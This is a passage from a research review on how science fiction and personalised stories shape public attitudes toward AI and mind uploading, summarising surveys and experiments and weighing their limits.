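The 2023 AIMS supplement included two statements about science fiction, "I am a sci-fi fan" and "Reality matches science fiction". Pauketat and colleagues found that people who identified more strongly as fans felt more positive emotions towards AI, trusted it more, cared more about how people treated it and gave more support to a bill of rights for sentient AI.

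People who thought that reality matches science fiction perceived slightly more risk from AI, but they also trusted it more, and the link with trust was stronger. This is puzzling because, in the survey as a whole, people who perceived more risk tended to trust AI less. People who see this match may take AI seriously and so expect both large benefits and large dangers. Or some people may tend to agree with survey statements in general, which would raise their scores on nearly everything.

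The statement is also vague. A respondent who agreed with it might have been thinking of the helpful computers in *Star Trek* or the murderous ones in *The Terminator*. Respondents had just answered a long list of questions about AI risk, which may have made them more willing to say that the world resembles science fiction.

Pauketat and colleagues speculate that fear of AI may be connected with science fiction, which often makes AI the villain. They also found that exposure to AI narratives was one of the most consistent predictors of people's attitudes. However, their measure of exposure combined films and comics with news, product descriptions and academic papers, and averaged the result with how often people used AI devices, so it can't isolate any effect of fiction.

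Research on gene editing suggests that fiction can make people see both more danger and more promise in a technology. In *Fictional scenarios, real concerns*, Eichmeier, Bao and colleagues report from a nationally representative US survey that people who paid more attention to science fiction perceived more risks and more benefits in editing human genes. Liberals and conservatives also had more similar levels of concern if they paid the most attention to science fiction. If the same were true of uploading, fans might divide less along party lines than other people. But the fans in this survey were also self-selected, so fiction may not have caused their views.

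### What happens when researchers choose the story?

Experiments avoid that problem because the researchers decide who sees what. In the one closest to uploading, *Empathetic Concern and Attitudes towards Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Brandt randomly assigned 102 American students to one of three versions of the scenes about the household copy in "White Christmas". The shortest lasted about four and a half minutes and showed her learning what she was. The next added her punishment, and the longest, at about 12 minutes, also showed her at work.

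Students who watched the longest version, which showed more mistreatment of the copy, felt more sympathy and concern for it than those who watched the shortest. Their general opinions did not change, so the extra mistreatment apparently did not make them warier of the technology. In all three groups, students mostly agreed that such a mind should not suffer cruelty (an average of 4.50 on a six-point scale). They leaned slightly against the ideas that humans should be able to own one (3.10) and that humanity would be better off with the technology (3.02).

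The study has serious limits. Every student saw at least the first scene, so there is no baseline to show whether that scene alone made them pessimistic. The analysis excluded 67 of the 169 people who started because they left answers incomplete. If the more upsetting versions drove more people away, the groups would not be comparable. Brandt also called the copy a "True AI" and did not ask whether anyone would be afraid of the copy. A clip of Chanda's revenge might have produced different answers.

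Experiments on other technologies show that fiction can make a machine more appealing. In one, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role gained a clearer idea of what such robots were. People with a clearer idea tended to feel more connected to robots, and those who felt more connected tended to be more willing to buy or use one. The results held two weeks later. Films about uploads could work the same way, by making a strange idea easier to picture.

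Frightening images may have little effect without an argument. In another experiment, part of a nationally representative US survey, some people saw pictures of menacing AIs from films, some read a short text about progress or about opening Pandora's box, and some did both. The text could change support for AI, with or without pictures, but pictures alone had no detectable effect. A newspaper article might therefore influence readers more than a still from *Transcendence* printed beside it.

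Stories can also change attitudes in unexpected ways. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Though critics often assume that such stories reduce trust in politics, there was no evidence of this. Someone who watched a film about a company enslaving an upload might likewise come to think that the upload was entitled to fight back. That change in moral judgement could make her more or less afraid of uploads, depending on whether she expected to be a target.

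#### Stories may matter more when opinions are new

People probably have fewer settled opinions about uploading than about most political subjects, so stories could be unusually influential. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used AI to help create personalised stories about future risks, to make the risks feel closer. Compared with a written scenario, the stories changed attitudes to satellite cybersecurity by 0.54 standard deviations, enough to move a typical participant past roughly 70% of the comparison group. Attitudes to science funding changed by only 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move a typical participant past about 56%.

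The most likely reason for the gap is that people already had views on science funding. Among people who had not created a story, political ideology explained 3.9% of the differences in opinion about science funding, compared with 0.7% for satellites. The researchers checked several other explanations, including differences between the samples, and none seemed to account for the gap.

Uploading looks more like satellites than like science funding, since no party has a position on it. But people who think uploading violates God's authority or the natural order already have firm beliefs, and a story may not move them much. The new stories also had an advantage over films because they were personal, whereas a viewer of *Transcendence* watches something happen to other people in a desert town.

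*The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) argues that researchers should test future technologies by placing people in controlled simulations of the future and measuring how they think and behave. It suggests that scientists have avoided this work because the results are so open to doubt, and that more immersive methods may be needed to make the results believable. To study uploads, a team could film several versions of a scene about an upload, changing a single detail, such as whether she has a thousand copies or has been mistreated. Some participants would watch an unrelated film. The team could then ask participants how safe they would feel living near her and compare the answers to see which part of the story frightened them.

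### How many people know these stories?

A frightening story can't teach much to people who have never come across it. Only 10% of Thornton and colleagues' participants had definitely watched *Upload*, and only 4% had definitely played *Soma*. The figures for the general public could be lower, since these volunteers may have been unusually curious about the subject.

Yet 31% of the same participants said they were very or extremely aware of mind uploading before they saw any clips. Most of them must have heard of it elsewhere, perhaps from *Black Mirror*, a news article or a conversation. Participants' opinion at that point was slightly favourable on balance, so whatever they had picked up from fiction had not left most of them hostile to the idea.

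Fiction about AI reaches far more people than fiction about uploads. Even people who have never seen *The Terminator* know it as a story about dangerous AI, and no story about uploads is as widely known. If the public sees emulations as a kind of AI, it could come to associate them with *The Terminator*, even though the film has no uploads in it.

Campaigners could speed this up. Activists who want to ban autonomous weapons call them "killer robots" and use images from popular culture to draw attention to a complicated issue, according to Good Authority, a website where political scientists write about their research. Opponents of emulation could use Will Caster in the same way, and supporters could answer with the couple in "San Junipero". Since few people know the stories about uploads, whichever side gets its example into the news first may have a considerable advantage.
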